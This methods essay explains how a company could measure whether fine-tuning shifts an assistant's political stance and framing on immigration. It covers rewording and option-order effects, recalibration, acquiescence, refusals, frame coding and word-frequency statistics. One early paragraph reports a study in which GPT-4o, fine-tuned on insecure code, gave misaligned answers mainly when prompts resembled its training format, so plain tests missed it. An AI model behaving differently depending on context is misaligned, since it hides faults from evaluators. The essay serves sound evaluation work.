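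Training can make a model more or less sensitive to wording. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) found that conventionally instruction-tuned models were often more sensitive to rewording than the models they started from. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), a Qwen model trained for consistent treatment of contrasting political prompts had by far the smallest variation in scores across five templates.

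Sometimes a shift appears mainly when the wording of a question resembles the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of ordinary conversations and insecure computer code. On plain questions unrelated to code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When they told the model to format its answers as a Python string, which resembles the training data, 22.3% were misaligned with only 20% insecure code. A test that used only plain questions would have missed almost all of this misalignment. The company should therefore include some question variants that look like its transcripts, perhaps with a greeting and an order number before the question about immigration.

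### Why some studies find small order effects

Einwiller and colleagues reversed the answer options in their test of authoritarian tendencies and concluded that order had no significant effect. For closed questions, the models' average score changed by 0.03 (95% interval −0.06 to 0.13), and models that scored high in one order generally scored high in the other (correlation 0.93). When the models answered in free text, the average changed by −0.03 and the correlation was 0.73. *Stance Drift* (2026) also reports that reversing the answer order only changed its summary measure from 0.570 to 0.584.

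These results don't rule out large effects on individual answers, because such effects can cancel out in an average. Einwiller and colleagues used 15 questionnaires that mix authoritarian statements with statements of the opposite view. If the last option is "strongly agree", a tendency to choose the last option raises the authoritarian score on the authoritarian statements and lowers it on the opposing ones. Similarly, in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, rewording sometimes flipped smaller models' votes on individual motions but hardly changed their overall ideological positions.

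Averaging may also explain why, unlike *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* found that rewording the prompt mattered more than reordering the options. In its three models with at least 70 billion parameters, rewording moved the average position on each axis of the Political Compass by 0.11 to 0.62 points on a scale from −10 to 10, while reordering moved it by 0.05 to 0.25. Each average covered 62 statements and many personas, so the effects of option order had many chances to cancel out, whereas a new instruction could push many answers the same way. Model size probably matters too, since reordering generally affected larger models less.

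A fixed order is still not safe for detecting a three-point shift. The 0.03 in Einwiller and colleagues' test is apparently a share of answers, or three percentage points, and the interval extends to 13. Their test also compares orders within each model, so it doesn't measure whether training changes the order effect. If a company's questions all concern immigration and all put the "looser" answer in the same place, order effects would cancel out far less than in a balanced questionnaire.

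### Measuring the shift across wordings

The company can protect itself by treating the wording as something to vary deliberately:

1. **Write several variants of each question.** Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used six paraphrases per question, written by a language model that followed a checklist. The variants should differ in layout and instructions as well as vocabulary.

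2. **Check that they keep the meaning.** Kaplan's procedure included a review of every paraphrase before use. A reviewer can ask whether a person with a fixed view on immigration would answer both versions the same way. "Should immigration rules be looser?" and "Should the country admit more workers?" fail this test, because someone could want simpler rules without more workers. Supposedly neutral phrases need checking too, as the templates in Chalkidis's study showed.

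3. **Counterbalance the option order.** Williams and colleagues flipped the options in half of their samples and converted the answers back before analysis. With three or more options, rotating them is better, because a simple reversal leaves a middle option in the middle. Varying only the words is not enough: Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, still found substantial order and label effects on 206 values questions after averaging over three prompt styles. Telling the model that the order is random does not eliminate the bias either, according to *GYROval* (2026). Open requests have no list of options, but if they mention both sides ("looser or stricter"), the company should swap those as well.

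4. **Give both models every variant.** This cancels $w_v$ and makes $c_v$ visible. The variants of a question are not independent evidence, so Kaplan compares the two models on each paraphrase but calculates confidence intervals by resampling whole questions. Six variants of 100 questions are still 100 questions, and how to divide a budget between the two depends on how much each contributes to the noise.

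5. **Report the shift for each variant, and its spread.** Suppose that six variants give shifts of +5, +4, +1, +6, −1 and +3 points. The mean is +3 and the standard deviation is 2.6. If each of these shifts has a standard error of about 2.2 points, chance could explain most of that spread, and there is little sign of an interaction. Now suppose that three variants give +11 and three give −5. The mean is again +3, but the standard deviation is 8.8, which is far too large to be chance. The company should then report that the shift depends on the wording, and which variants go which way, because a general claim that support rose by three points would describe none of them.

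## Has the opinion changed, or only the way of answering?

Even when both models get the same wordings, training may change how a model interprets a question or how readily it agrees. Suppose the assistant now agrees more often that "immigration should be made easier". It may have become more supportive of admitting people, or it may just be readier to agree with whatever a customer says. It may even have started to read "easier" as meaning shorter forms and faster replies, which customers often ask for. All three changes would raise the rate of agreement, but only the first is a change of stance on immigration.

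### Real change, recalibration and redefinition

Researchers who survey people have the same problem. In 1976, Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager, who studied programmes for improving organisations, distinguished three kinds of change in survey answers. Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson (1980), in *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change*, define them as follows:

- **Gamma change** is redefinition. After a course on "peer leadership", employees may understand the term differently, so their ratings before and after concern different things.
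- **Beta change** is recalibration. An employee rates some behaviour 2 before the course and rates identical behaviour 3 afterwards.
- **Alpha change** is real change, and a researcher can only claim it after ruling out the other two.

To detect recalibration, Bedeian and colleagues have employees rate both how things are and how they would like them to be. The method assumes that what people want stays the same, so if an employee's ideal ratings all rise by one point, their use of the scale has shifted by one point. A rise from 3 to 4 in their rating of how things are then reflects no real change.

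Fixed texts are a better yardstick than a model's ideals, which the training could change too. The company could show both models the same 20 invented policies and ask them to rate how much each would loosen the rules, from 1 to 5. A model can answer this without taking a side. If the trained model rates all the policies about half a point higher, it has recalibrated the scale. If it now ranks "accept applications online" above "double the number of work visas", it has redefined "loosen".

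### Which parameter moves

An item response model expresses these distinctions in numbers. In a simple version, the probability of agreeing with a statement is

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{agree})=\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=a(\theta-b).$$

Here $\theta$ is the respondent's attitude, the tendency that all the questions are supposed to measure. The parameter $b$ is the attitude at which agreement reaches 50%, and $a$ is how steeply agreement rises with the attitude.

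A change of attitude moves $\theta$ and so affects every question, whereas a change in one question affects only its own $b$ or $a$. *Response shift in health-related quality of life measures* uses a linear version of the model, in which a question's intercept corresponds to $b$ and its slope to $a$. According to the paper, uniform recalibration changes the intercept, and redefinition makes the slope zero at only one of the two times.

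Suppose that the baseline model has $\theta=0$ and answers three questions with $a=1$.

| What the training changes | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 40% | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Attitude: $\theta$ rises from 0 to 0.12 | 43% | 63% | 22% | 43% |
| Question 1 only: $b$ falls from 0.41 to 0.28 | 43% | 60% | 20% | 41% |
| All questions: $a$ falls from 1 to 0.5 | 45% | 55% | 33% | 44% |

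A company that asked only question 1 couldn't distinguish a change of attitude from a change in the question. The last row is the most misleading because the average rises by four points, more than it does when the attitude itself changes. It rises because the replies have become less closely tied to the attitude, which moves all three shares towards 50%, and two of them started below 50%.

A comparison of averages is safe if the questions have measurement invariance. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, defines this as

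$$F(x\mid w,v)=F(x\mid w),$$

where $F$ is the probability distribution of the answers $x$, $w$ is the attitude and $v$ is the group the respondent belongs to. In this case, the groups are "before training" and "after training". If you know the model's attitude, knowing whether it has had the training should tell you nothing more about its answers. When a question violates this condition, researchers say that it shows differential item functioning.

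*Do Cross-Group Differences in Life Satisfaction Reflect Measurement Bias or True Differences* distinguishes three degrees of invariance. Configural invariance means that the same questions measure the concept in both groups. Metric invariance also requires equal slopes, and scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well. Comparing averages generally requires scalar invariance.

Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, argue that a few items that work differently in two groups need not prevent a comparison, provided that the other items put both groups on a common scale. They compared students in Minnesota and Nanjing who had rated their mood on five words such as "nervous" and "tense". The Minnesota students had a higher average total, 11.3 against 9.6, but they called it premature to conclude from this that the Minnesota students'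 mood was worse. Four of the words had similar slopes in both groups, but "distressed" had a slope of 1.10 in Minnesota and 1.57 in Nanjing.

### Anchor questions and how they fail

We cannot tell from the data alone whether the attitude or the questions changed. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) explain in *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* that if the attitude $\theta$ and every question's $b$ rise by the same amount, every probability stays the same. So if $b$ falls by 0.12 on every question, the answers look exactly as they would if $\theta$ had risen by 0.12.

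Researchers get around this by assuming that certain questions, called anchors, still measure the attitude in the same way. They attribute any change in the answers to the anchors to a change in the attitude, then check whether answers to the other questions changed by a different amount.

A common way to choose anchors, described in *Anchor Point Selection* (Strobl, Kopf and colleagues, 2021), is to test each question against all the others and keep the four that differ least. This method assumes that changes in individual questions cancel out, and it produces many false alarms when they don't. Other methods assume that most questions haven't changed individually. Chen and colleagues choose the attitude change that makes the total size of the individual changes as small as possible. When all questions have the same $a$, this is the median change in log odds. If eight questions rise by 0.1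 and two rise by 1.1, the median gives the correct attitude change of 0.1, while the mean gives 0.3 because of the two odd questions.

If the anchors change too, the analysis produces two errors. For example, the company's anchors might all begin "I would welcome", and customer-service training might make the model more likely to agree with any sentence that starts this way. The results would then show a rise in the attitude even though it hasn't changed. Another question that still gets 40% agreement would appear to have shifted in the opposite direction. Strobl and colleagues warn that with real data, researchers can't check whether they selected the anchors correctly. The company would need outside evidence, such as the test with 20 fixed policies.

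The analysis is also harder when opinions on different policies move separately. In the running example, support rose by 8 points on work visas and fell by 2 on asylum. An analysis with a single $\theta$ could label the asylum questions as faulty, even though the model's stance on asylum did change. Strobl and colleagues recommend looking for clusters of questions that move together, since these may reveal a second attitude. The company also can't estimate $a$ and $b$ separately with only one baseline and one trained model, because each model supplies just one log odds per question. It would need more models with different attitudes, such as copies saved at several points during training.

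### Agreement bias

Agreement bias, or acquiescence, is a tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. A change in this way of answering is easy to detect without the methods above, by asking the model about two opposite statements.

| | Agrees with "make immigration easier" | Agrees with "make it harder" | Balanced score | Agreement level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
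| Trained model | 55% | 55% | 0 | 55% |

The balanced score is half the difference between the two percentages, and the agreement level is half their sum. Here the balanced score hasn't moved, but the model has become more likely to agree with either statement, so a company that used only the first statement would wrongly report that support for easier immigration had risen by five points. A real shift of five points would give 55% and 45%, which is a balanced score of 5 and an unchanged agreement level.

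*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) applied this decomposition to the answers that 56 models and about 21,000 people gave to a personality questionnaire. People who agreed with statements like "I worry about things" tended to reject statements like "I keep my cool" (correlation −0.82). Models that agreed more with one kind of statement also tended to agree more with the other (+0.68). Across five traits, a general lean towards one end of the scale accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people. Five models gave the same number for all 300 statements.

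The bias was weaker in the ten proprietary models, but still present. Some models tended to agree and others to disagree, so the company can't assume a direction and correct for it. Meyer and colleagues compared different models on personality and risk, not one model's politics before and after training. Still, if this bias can cause most of the difference between two models, it can cause a three-point difference.

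A model may also lean towards a particular word. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) gave five models questions about legal texts in five wordings. One wording offered a choice between two named answers. Another asked a yes/no question about the first answer, so that "no" was equivalent to choosing the second. In English, the models gave the second answer or its equivalent 31% to 203% more often with the yes/no wording. When Braun asked "Do you disagree that …?", four of the five models still leaned towards "no", although "no" now meant the opposite. The company should therefore vary the answer words as well as the statements.

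A low agreement level isn't always a bias. A respondent who wants to keep the present rules will consistently reject both "easier" and "harder".

### More neutral replies

Training can also make a model take sides less often. In the table, both trained models support looser rules ten points less often than the baseline model.

| | Support | Neutral | Oppose | Support minus oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
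| Baseline model | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0 |
| Trained model that is more neutral | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0 |
| Trained model that is more opposed | 30% | 20% | 50% | −20 |

Tracking only support would give the same result for both, and tracking only the balance would miss the doubling of neutral replies. The company should publish all three shares, since no single number can distinguish the three rows.

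An item response model can represent neutral replies with two boundaries on the attitude scale, one between oppose and neutral and one between neutral and support. In the second row of the table, the boundaries have moved apart while $\theta$ has stayed in the middle. This changes what customers read, possibly as the developers wanted, but it favours neither side. A judge that started to mistake cautious support and cautious opposition for neutrality would produce the same figures.

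### Refusals

Unlike a refusal, a neutral reply discusses the issue, but it doesn't take a side. Survey researchers treat a refusal as non-response. The answer is missing, and people who refuse may differ from those who reply.

Suppose that the company asks each model 1,000 questions. The baseline model refuses 50 and supports looser rules in 380 replies. The trained model refuses 100 and supports looser rules in 387. The size of the shift depends on what the company wants to know:

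- As a share of everything customers see, support went from 38.0% to 38.7%, a rise of 0.7 points.
- As a share of the questions each model answered, it went from 40% (380 of 950) to 43% (387 of 900), a rise of 3 points.
- If the company wants to know what the models would have said without refusing, the data only give bounds.

Let $S_0$ and $S_1$ be the shares of all questions on which the baseline and trained models gave a supportive reply, and $R_0$ and $R_1$ the shares they refused. The lowest possible shift assumes that every refusal by the baseline model hid support and that no refusal by the trained model did. The highest assumes the reverse:

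$$S_1-(S_0+R_0)\;\le\;\Delta\;\le\;(S_1+R_1)-S_0.$$

Here the bounds are 38.7 − 43.0 = −4.3 points and 48.7 − 38.0 = +10.7 points, before allowing for sampling error. The distance between them is always the sum of the two refusal rates. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites refusal rates near 30% for standard human questionnaires, and at that rate the bounds would be 60 points apart. Reducing refusals is therefore better than correcting for them. The company can ask a refused question several more times and use the replies it gets, if it is willing to assume that the missing replies would have been similar.

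The rule for scoring unusable replies can create an apparent shift in opinion. Shen and colleagues divide each unusable reply equally among the options. Suppose a model supports one of two options 80% of the time and then begins to refuse a fifth of the questions, chosen at random. Its measured support falls to 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%, although its stance on the questions it still answers hasn't changed.

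### Split ballots, panels and fresh conversations

In a split-ballot experiment, researchers randomly divide respondents into groups and give each group a different wording of the question. Each person sees only one wording because someone who has just answered one version will remember it when answering the other. In a panel, researchers interview the same people again later. Smith and Stephenson, in *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments*, note that researchers use repeated questions to measure both measurement error and true change. This is a problem because someone who gives a different answer the second time may have changed their mind or may just have answered carelessly.

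Both designs are easier to use with a model. If the service's memory features are off, each new conversation starts with no memory of the others, so the company can give both models every wording. It can also ask the baseline model the same question twice. Because the model doesn't change in between, any difference between the two sets of answers is error, and the company can compare the difference after training with that error.

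*Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* describes a 1979 study in which participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after a programme meant to reduce dogmatism, although they said in interviews that it had helped. They had apparently recalibrated, judging themselves by a stricter standard than before. The researchers proposed also asking people afterwards to rate their former selves, so that they would apply the same standard to both. Researchers can't go back and question people as they were before a programme, but a company that has kept a copy of the baseline model can question it again. Recalibration can still affect the comparison, because each model applies its own standard when it picks a number from a scale. With open requests, one judge can apply the same standard to both models' replies.

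These advantages disappear if the company puts many questions in one conversation, because each answer can then influence the next. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* cites a finding that models moved towards socially desirable answers by up to 1.2 standard deviations as the number of questions grew. Some studies still need long conversations. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, asked all 143 questions in each conversation and treated each conversation as one respondent, to measure how answers to different questions are related. Meyer and colleagues instead treated each model as one respondent. The company can get a precise picture of one trained model from 1,000 fresh conversations, but they are not like interviews with 1,000 different people.

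### Do human questionnaires measure anything stable in a model?

Sceptics question whether personality tests measure the same thing in language models as in people, a property called measurement invariance. *Position* (2025) argues that if a test lacks this property, then either the test is flawed or personality works differently in models, if they have one at all. Agreement among a questionnaire's items, the usual check, offers little reassurance. Meyer and colleagues found that when nearly all the items were worded in the same direction, the models' answers had reliability scores of 0.85 to 0.96, which researchers would normally take as evidence of a coherent trait. When the questionnaires balanced items worded in opposite directions, the correlations between items fell to about zero.

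A model's average answers may match people's even when the correlations between its answers differ from theirs. Libovický found that one Mistral model's average answers to the World Values Survey were about as close to Americans' as some Western countries' averages are to each other. But its pattern of correlations between answers was 1.62 units from the American pattern, while countries' patterns were 0.64 to 0.95 units from each other. Williams and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning brought the frequency of each of a model's answers closer to that in demographic groups but did not reproduce the correlations between the groups' answers.

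Some evidence points the other way. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tested models that imitated particular people and found configural invariance for a personality questionnaire in many conditions, though in others some items had to be removed. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) concludes that models preserve the human structure of questions about work performance. On a work engagement questionnaire, however, the models' similarity to people averaged 0.86, compared with 0.76 expected by chance, and 10 of the 37 models did no better than chance.

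Defenders can also point out that surveys of people often fail the same test. *GYROval* describes a dispute over an established index of "emancipative values" that lacks invariance across countries. The index's creator considers strict invariance an unreasonable requirement, but others reply that ignoring violations distorts the conclusions.

The sceptics have the stronger argument about comparing models with people. But the company is comparing a model with an earlier version of itself, so its questions only have to work the same way before and after the training, even if they don't measure in a model what they measure in a person. The company can test parts of this requirement with opposite statements and fixed policies. If the questions pass, a change in the balanced score is good evidence that the model's answers to such questions have shifted, whether or not the questionnaire measures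 anything that should be called an attitude. Only the replies to open requests can show whether customers will see the same shift.

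## How can a change in framing or emphasis be measured?

A stance score misses changes in framing and emphasis. For example, it would miss the difference between these two invented replies to a customer who asks whether the country should admit more seasonal workers.

| Sentence | Baseline model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The country should admit more seasonal workers. | The country should admit more seasonal workers. |
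| 2 | A legal permit protects them from employers who underpay. | Farms cannot fill their vacancies. |
| 3 | Farms cannot fill their vacancies. | The workers pay taxes and spend money locally. |
| 4 | Housing near the farms is short, though. | Online applications would save employers money. |

Both replies support looser rules, but a customer who reads the second learns nothing about underpaid workers or the housing shortage.

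A single score for political slant can leave out how a source expresses that slant. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate over 400,000 episodes from six American stations on a scale from liberal to conservative. Eight features, such as blame for each party and support for each party's views, explained 73% of the variation in these ratings. MSNBC and CNN attacked Republican views more than they affirmed Democratic ones, while Fox News affirmed Republican views more than it attacked Democratic ones.

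Researchers usually measure such differences by content analysis, in which people sort texts into categories under written rules and then count the results.

### A codebook of frames

A frame, in Entman's sense, makes some aspects of a subject prominent and promotes a definition of the problem, an explanation of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. This definition describes what a frame does, but it doesn't give coders (people who label texts) a list of frames.

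In *Tracking the Development of Media Frames within and across Policy Issues*, Boydstun, Card and colleagues (2014) list fourteen framing categories meant to work for any policy issue: economics, capacity and resources, morality, fairness and equality, constitutionality, policy evaluation, crime and punishment, security, health and safety, quality of life, cultural identity, public opinion, politics, and external relations. They add an "other" category, which was the main frame in at most 1.5% of the news stories they coded on each of three issues.

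Tone is recorded separately from frame. A story about immigration has a positive tone if it would please supporters of less restrictive laws. Frame and tone can vary independently. For example, "We should open our doors to those in need" and "Immigrants weaken the moral fiber of our society" both use the morality frame but have opposite tones.

A codebook sets out the rules for assigning the categories. *Policy Frames Codebook* (Boydstun, Card and colleagues, 2020) has 44 pages of rules, and the invented sentences below follow them.

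| Sentence | Category |
|---|---|
| "Newcomers pay more in taxes than they cost." | Economics |
| "The town has too few classrooms for new arrivals." | Capacity and resources |
| "The town has no money left for new classrooms." | Both of the above |
| "The government deported him." | Crime and punishment |
| "A court will hear his deportation case." | Legality |

Some rules are arbitrary, such as counting mentions of refugees as health and safety. This is harmless if coders apply the same rule to both models, but it can mislead someone interpreting the result. A company that reports more "health" framing may only have found more mentions of refugees. It can avoid this by adding narrower categories under the general ones, such as "employers underpay migrants" under fairness.

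### From replies to labels

The company next has to choose the unit of analysis, the piece of text that gets a label. This could be a whole reply, a sentence or any passage the coder selects. Freely selected passages are hard to code consistently. *The Media Frames Corpus* (Card, Boydstun and colleagues, 2015) describes two coders of the same newspaper editorial who both marked a reference to cultural identity, but one marked about 50 characters more than the other. Sentences are a good compromise because they have fixed boundaries and the company can use them to measure how much of a reply each frame takes up.

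Coders then need practice. Card and colleagues employed 19 undergraduates, who worked in rounds of about 100 articles each. The students got little feedback at first, but later they learned how often they agreed with each other and discussed the most troublesome pairs of categories in weekly meetings. In the final stage, pairs who disagreed on an article's main frame met to try to settle it. Agreement on immigration articles was significantly higher in this stage than in the first, although only one student took part in both. The codebook had also improved, so this wasn't a controlled experiment.

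If the company codes the baseline replies in March, clarifies the codebook in April and codes the trained model's replies in May, the new rules can produce an apparent shift. It should use practice replies to finish the codebook, then code both models' replies together.

The coders shouldn't know which model wrote a reply, and the replies should come in random order. Otherwise, a coder who expects customer-service training to make the assistant more businesslike may label too many of the trained model's replies as economic. The training may also leave telltale phrases, such as "Thanks for reaching out!", which the company should remove before coding. Each coder should get the same number of replies from each model. Card and colleagues' student coders each found an average of between 2.0 and 3.7 frames per article, so giving one model's replies to a generous coder and the other's to a strict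 one would create a large false difference.

### Krippendorff's alpha

At least two people should code some of the same replies independently, to show how reliable the labels are. The percentage of labels on which they agree can be misleading, because two coders who almost always answer "no" will agree often by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

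In this invented example, two coders decide whether each of 100 replies uses a fairness frame and whether it uses an economic one.

| | Fairness | Economics |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 10 | 45 |
| Only one says yes | 10 | 10 |
| Both say no | 80 | 45 |
| Observed disagreement, $D_o$ | 10% | 10% |
| "Yes" labels, out of 200 | 30 | 100 |
| Expected disagreement, $D_e$ | 25.6% | 50.3% |
| **Alpha** | **0.61** | **0.80** |

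The expected disagreement for a frame is the chance that two labels drawn at random from all 200 of its labels differ. For fairness, this is 2 × 30 × 170 / (200 × 199), or 25.6%. The coders agree on 90% of replies for each frame, but this is less impressive for fairness because it is rare. Researchers often want an alpha of at least 0.8 and treat results between 0.67 and 0.8 as tentative.

Alpha depends heavily on the unit being coded. Card and colleagues found average alphas between 0.08 and 0.23 for passages that coders selected freely, using a version that penalises differences in where a passage starts and ends. They consider this version too harsh for their purposes, and also argue that some disagreement is informative because readers can reasonably interpret the same text differently.

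Coding errors make a shift look smaller even when they are equally common for both models. Suppose coders notice the fairness frame in 80% of the replies that use it, and wrongly see it in 5% of those that don't. A true rise from 20% to 26% would then appear as a rise from 20% to 24.5%. Statistical methods can correct for this, but they require an estimate of the error rates. A high alpha doesn't rule out such errors, because two coders can share the same misunderstanding.

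### Four measures of emphasis

Once the replies have labels, the company can measure emphasis in several ways. The table shows four measures for the replies about seasonal workers. All four exclude the opening sentence, which only states a position.

| Measure | Baseline model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reply use the fairness frame? | Yes | No |
| Share of sentences about economics | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
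| Which frame comes first? | Fairness | Economics |
| Expected considerations omitted, out of six | 3 | 4 |

The simplest measure is the share of replies that use a given frame. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages*, calculate it for news headlines written by language models and call it the frame ratio. This measure suits headlines, which have room for only one or two frames, but in longer replies it counts a passing mention of fairness the same as three paragraphs about it.

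The company can measure this difference by the share of sentences or words that use each frame, as long as it decides in advance how to count a sentence that uses two. Some customers will only read the beginning, so the company could also report how often each frame comes first.

Omissions are harder to measure because there is nothing in the text to label. The company needs a list of considerations that a reply could be expected to include. For seasonal workers, the list might be labour shortages, taxes, workers' rights, housing, public services and local wages. The baseline reply leaves out taxes, public services and local wages, while the trained model's reply leaves out workers' rights, housing, public services and local wages.

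The source of this list can bias the result. If the company compiles it from the baseline model's replies, the trained model gets no credit for new considerations it raises, so it will tend to look less complete. Instead, people who favour looser rules and people who favour stricter ones could both contribute to the list before they see any replies. An omission isn't always a fault, since a customer who asks only about housing doesn't need a paragraph on taxes.

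The question itself can introduce a frame. *Framing the Narrative* compared questions that presented immigration as a pressure on public services with questions that presented it as a contribution to economic growth. Across ten models and ten political topics, opposing premises moved the models' stance by an average of 1.14 points on a five-point scale. A model that discusses growth after a customer mentions it may simply be answering the question. The company should therefore analyse frames already present in the question separately from those the model introduces.

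All of these measures depend on reply length. A longer reply has more room for every frame, so if training makes replies longer, a larger share will probably use each frame and omissions will probably become less common. This changes what customers read, but it doesn't show that the model has come to prefer any particular frame. The company should report average reply length alongside the other results and check whether the differences remain among replies of similar length.

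### Shares that add up to one

If a reply devotes more of its text to one frame, it must devote less to the others. This can make one change look like several:

| Frame | Baseline: words | Baseline: share | Trained: words | Trained: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 100 | 50% | 150 | 60% |
| Fairness | 60 | 30% | 60 | 24% |
| Security | 40 | 20% | 40 | 16% |
| **Total** | **200** | **100%** | **250** | **100%** |

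The trained model has added 50 words about economics and changed nothing else, but all three shares have changed. If the company tested each share separately, it might report three significant shifts, although two of them follow from the rise in the economics share. The tests can't be independent, because any two shares determine the third. The same applies when coders choose one main frame per reply. If they instead record every frame a reply uses, two shares no longer determine the third, though the shares may still be related.

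One remedy is to compare the ratios between frames. The ratio of fairness to security is 60 to 40 in both models, so its logarithm stays at 0.41. The logarithm of the ratio of economics to fairness rises from 0.51 to 0.92, which correctly identifies economics as the frame that grew. If some frames get no words, the company has to add a small number to each count, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. It can also run a single test of whether the whole set of shares has changed before looking at individual frames.

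The shares are still worth reporting, because fairness does take up a smaller part of the trained model's replies and a reader may well notice it less.

### Finding words that became more common

A codebook only finds the frames that someone thought to include. To look for others, the company can compare how often the two models use each word, but the obvious ways of ranking the words work badly. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) showed this with speeches about abortion in the US Senate. Ranking words by the difference between their shares of each party's words filled the lists with words like "the" and "to", whose large counts vary a lot by chance. Ranking by ratios favoured rare words instead. The odds of a Republican using "April" were 7.4 times those of a Democrat, compared with 5.4 times for forms of "baby".

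Deleting very common words doesn't solve this. It would remove "her", which has obvious political content in a debate about abortion, and leave other frequent words at the top of the list.

One of their solutions starts from the log-odds ratio. Let $y_{0w}$ and $y_{1w}$ be the number of times the baseline and trained models use word $w$, and let $n_0$ and $n_1$ be their total numbers of words. Then

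$$\delta_w=\ln\frac{y_{1w}+\alpha_w}{n_1+\alpha_0-y_{1w}-\alpha_w}-\ln\frac{y_{0w}+\alpha_w}{n_0+\alpha_0-y_{0w}-\alpha_w}.$$

The terms $\alpha_w$ and $\alpha_0$ come from an informative Dirichlet prior, which in effect adds $\alpha_0$ words of ordinary text to each model's replies. Each word appears in this extra text at its usual rate, so $\alpha_w$ is $\alpha_0$ times the word's share of some larger collection of text. The prior pulls the estimates towards no difference, especially for rare words, and a larger $\alpha_0$ strengthens this effect. Neither term is related to Krippendorff's alpha.

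The final step is to divide by the approximate standard error:

$$z_w=\frac{\delta_w}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{y_{1w}+\alpha_w}+\dfrac{1}{y_{0w}+\alpha_w}}}.$$

Suppose each model has written 200,000 words and $\alpha_0$ is 10,000. In ordinary text, "the" makes up 5% of words, "employers" 0.1% and "Tuesday" 0.002%, so their $\alpha_w$ values are 500, 10 and 0.2.

| Word | Baseline uses | Trained uses | Change in share (points) | $\delta_w$ | Standard error | $z_w$ |
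|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 10,000 | 10,150 | +0.075 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 1.1 |
| employers | 200 | 280 | +0.040 | 0.32 | 0.09 | **3.6** |
| Tuesday | 1 | 6 | +0.0025 | 1.64 | 1.00 | 1.6 |

"The" has the largest change in share and "Tuesday" has the largest log-odds ratio, but only "employers" stands out once the calculation allows for chance. In the Senate speeches, this method put "infant" and "brutal" in the Republican top 20 in place of words like "the" and "of".

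The $z$ scores still overstate the evidence. The formula treats each word as an independent random draw, but a reply that mentions employers once is likely to mention them again. If a few replies supply most of the 80 extra uses, the evidence is much weaker than a $z$ score of 3.6 implies. Resampling whole questions gives a more accurate standard error. The company also needs to correct for multiple tests, because it is comparing thousands of words.

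A change in length can also distort the measure. Suppose both models use "rents" 300 times, but the trained model adds 40 words of courtesies to each of its 1,000 replies. Its total rises from 200,000 words to 240,000, so "rents" makes up a smaller share. With an $\alpha_w$ of 15, the $z$ score is −2.2, which looks like a significant fall, although the model mentions rents as often as before. In this example, either removing the courtesies first or counting the replies that contain "rents" would fix the problem, but that count tends to rise when replies get longer for other reasons.

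Changes of style are harder to remove. After training on customer-service transcripts, a model may write "you can apply" where it used to write "migrants can apply". This could be just a friendlier tone, or the model could now be presenting immigration as paperwork. The word "employers" is just as ambiguous, because it can appear in a sentence about vacancies or exploitation. Someone has to read a sample of the replies that contain each word before calling the change a shift in framing.

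### An audit of ChatGPT before the 2026 midterms

The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) offers a good model for separating a small difference from the ordinary variation between replies. It describes an audit of personalisation that Princeton researchers ran in the four days before the US midterm elections, with 160 ChatGPT users recruited from five states with competitive Senate races. Each question went through a participant's own account four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off.

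Two judge models from different companies, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Each judge was given the four answers together in random order, without being told which ones used memory. Rating them together probably makes small differences easier to detect, but the rating of one answer can then depend on the other three.

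The researchers then compared the gaps between answers. Suppose the two answers without memory score −1 and 0, and the two with memory score +1 and +2. The four gaps between an answer with memory and one without are 2, 3, 1 and 2 points, averaging 2. But two answers in the same setting also differ by 1 point, so only the excess of 1 point is evidence that memory made a difference.

In the audit, the average gap between personalised and non-personalised answers was 0.12 standard deviations larger than the gap between two non-personalised answers (p < 0.001). This is about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. The excess shows that memory affects the answers, but it doesn't measure how far they moved. In the invented example, the excess is 1 point although the averages are 2 points apart.

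Gaps also capture movements in opposite directions, which matters here because answers moved towards each participant's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations (p < 0.05).

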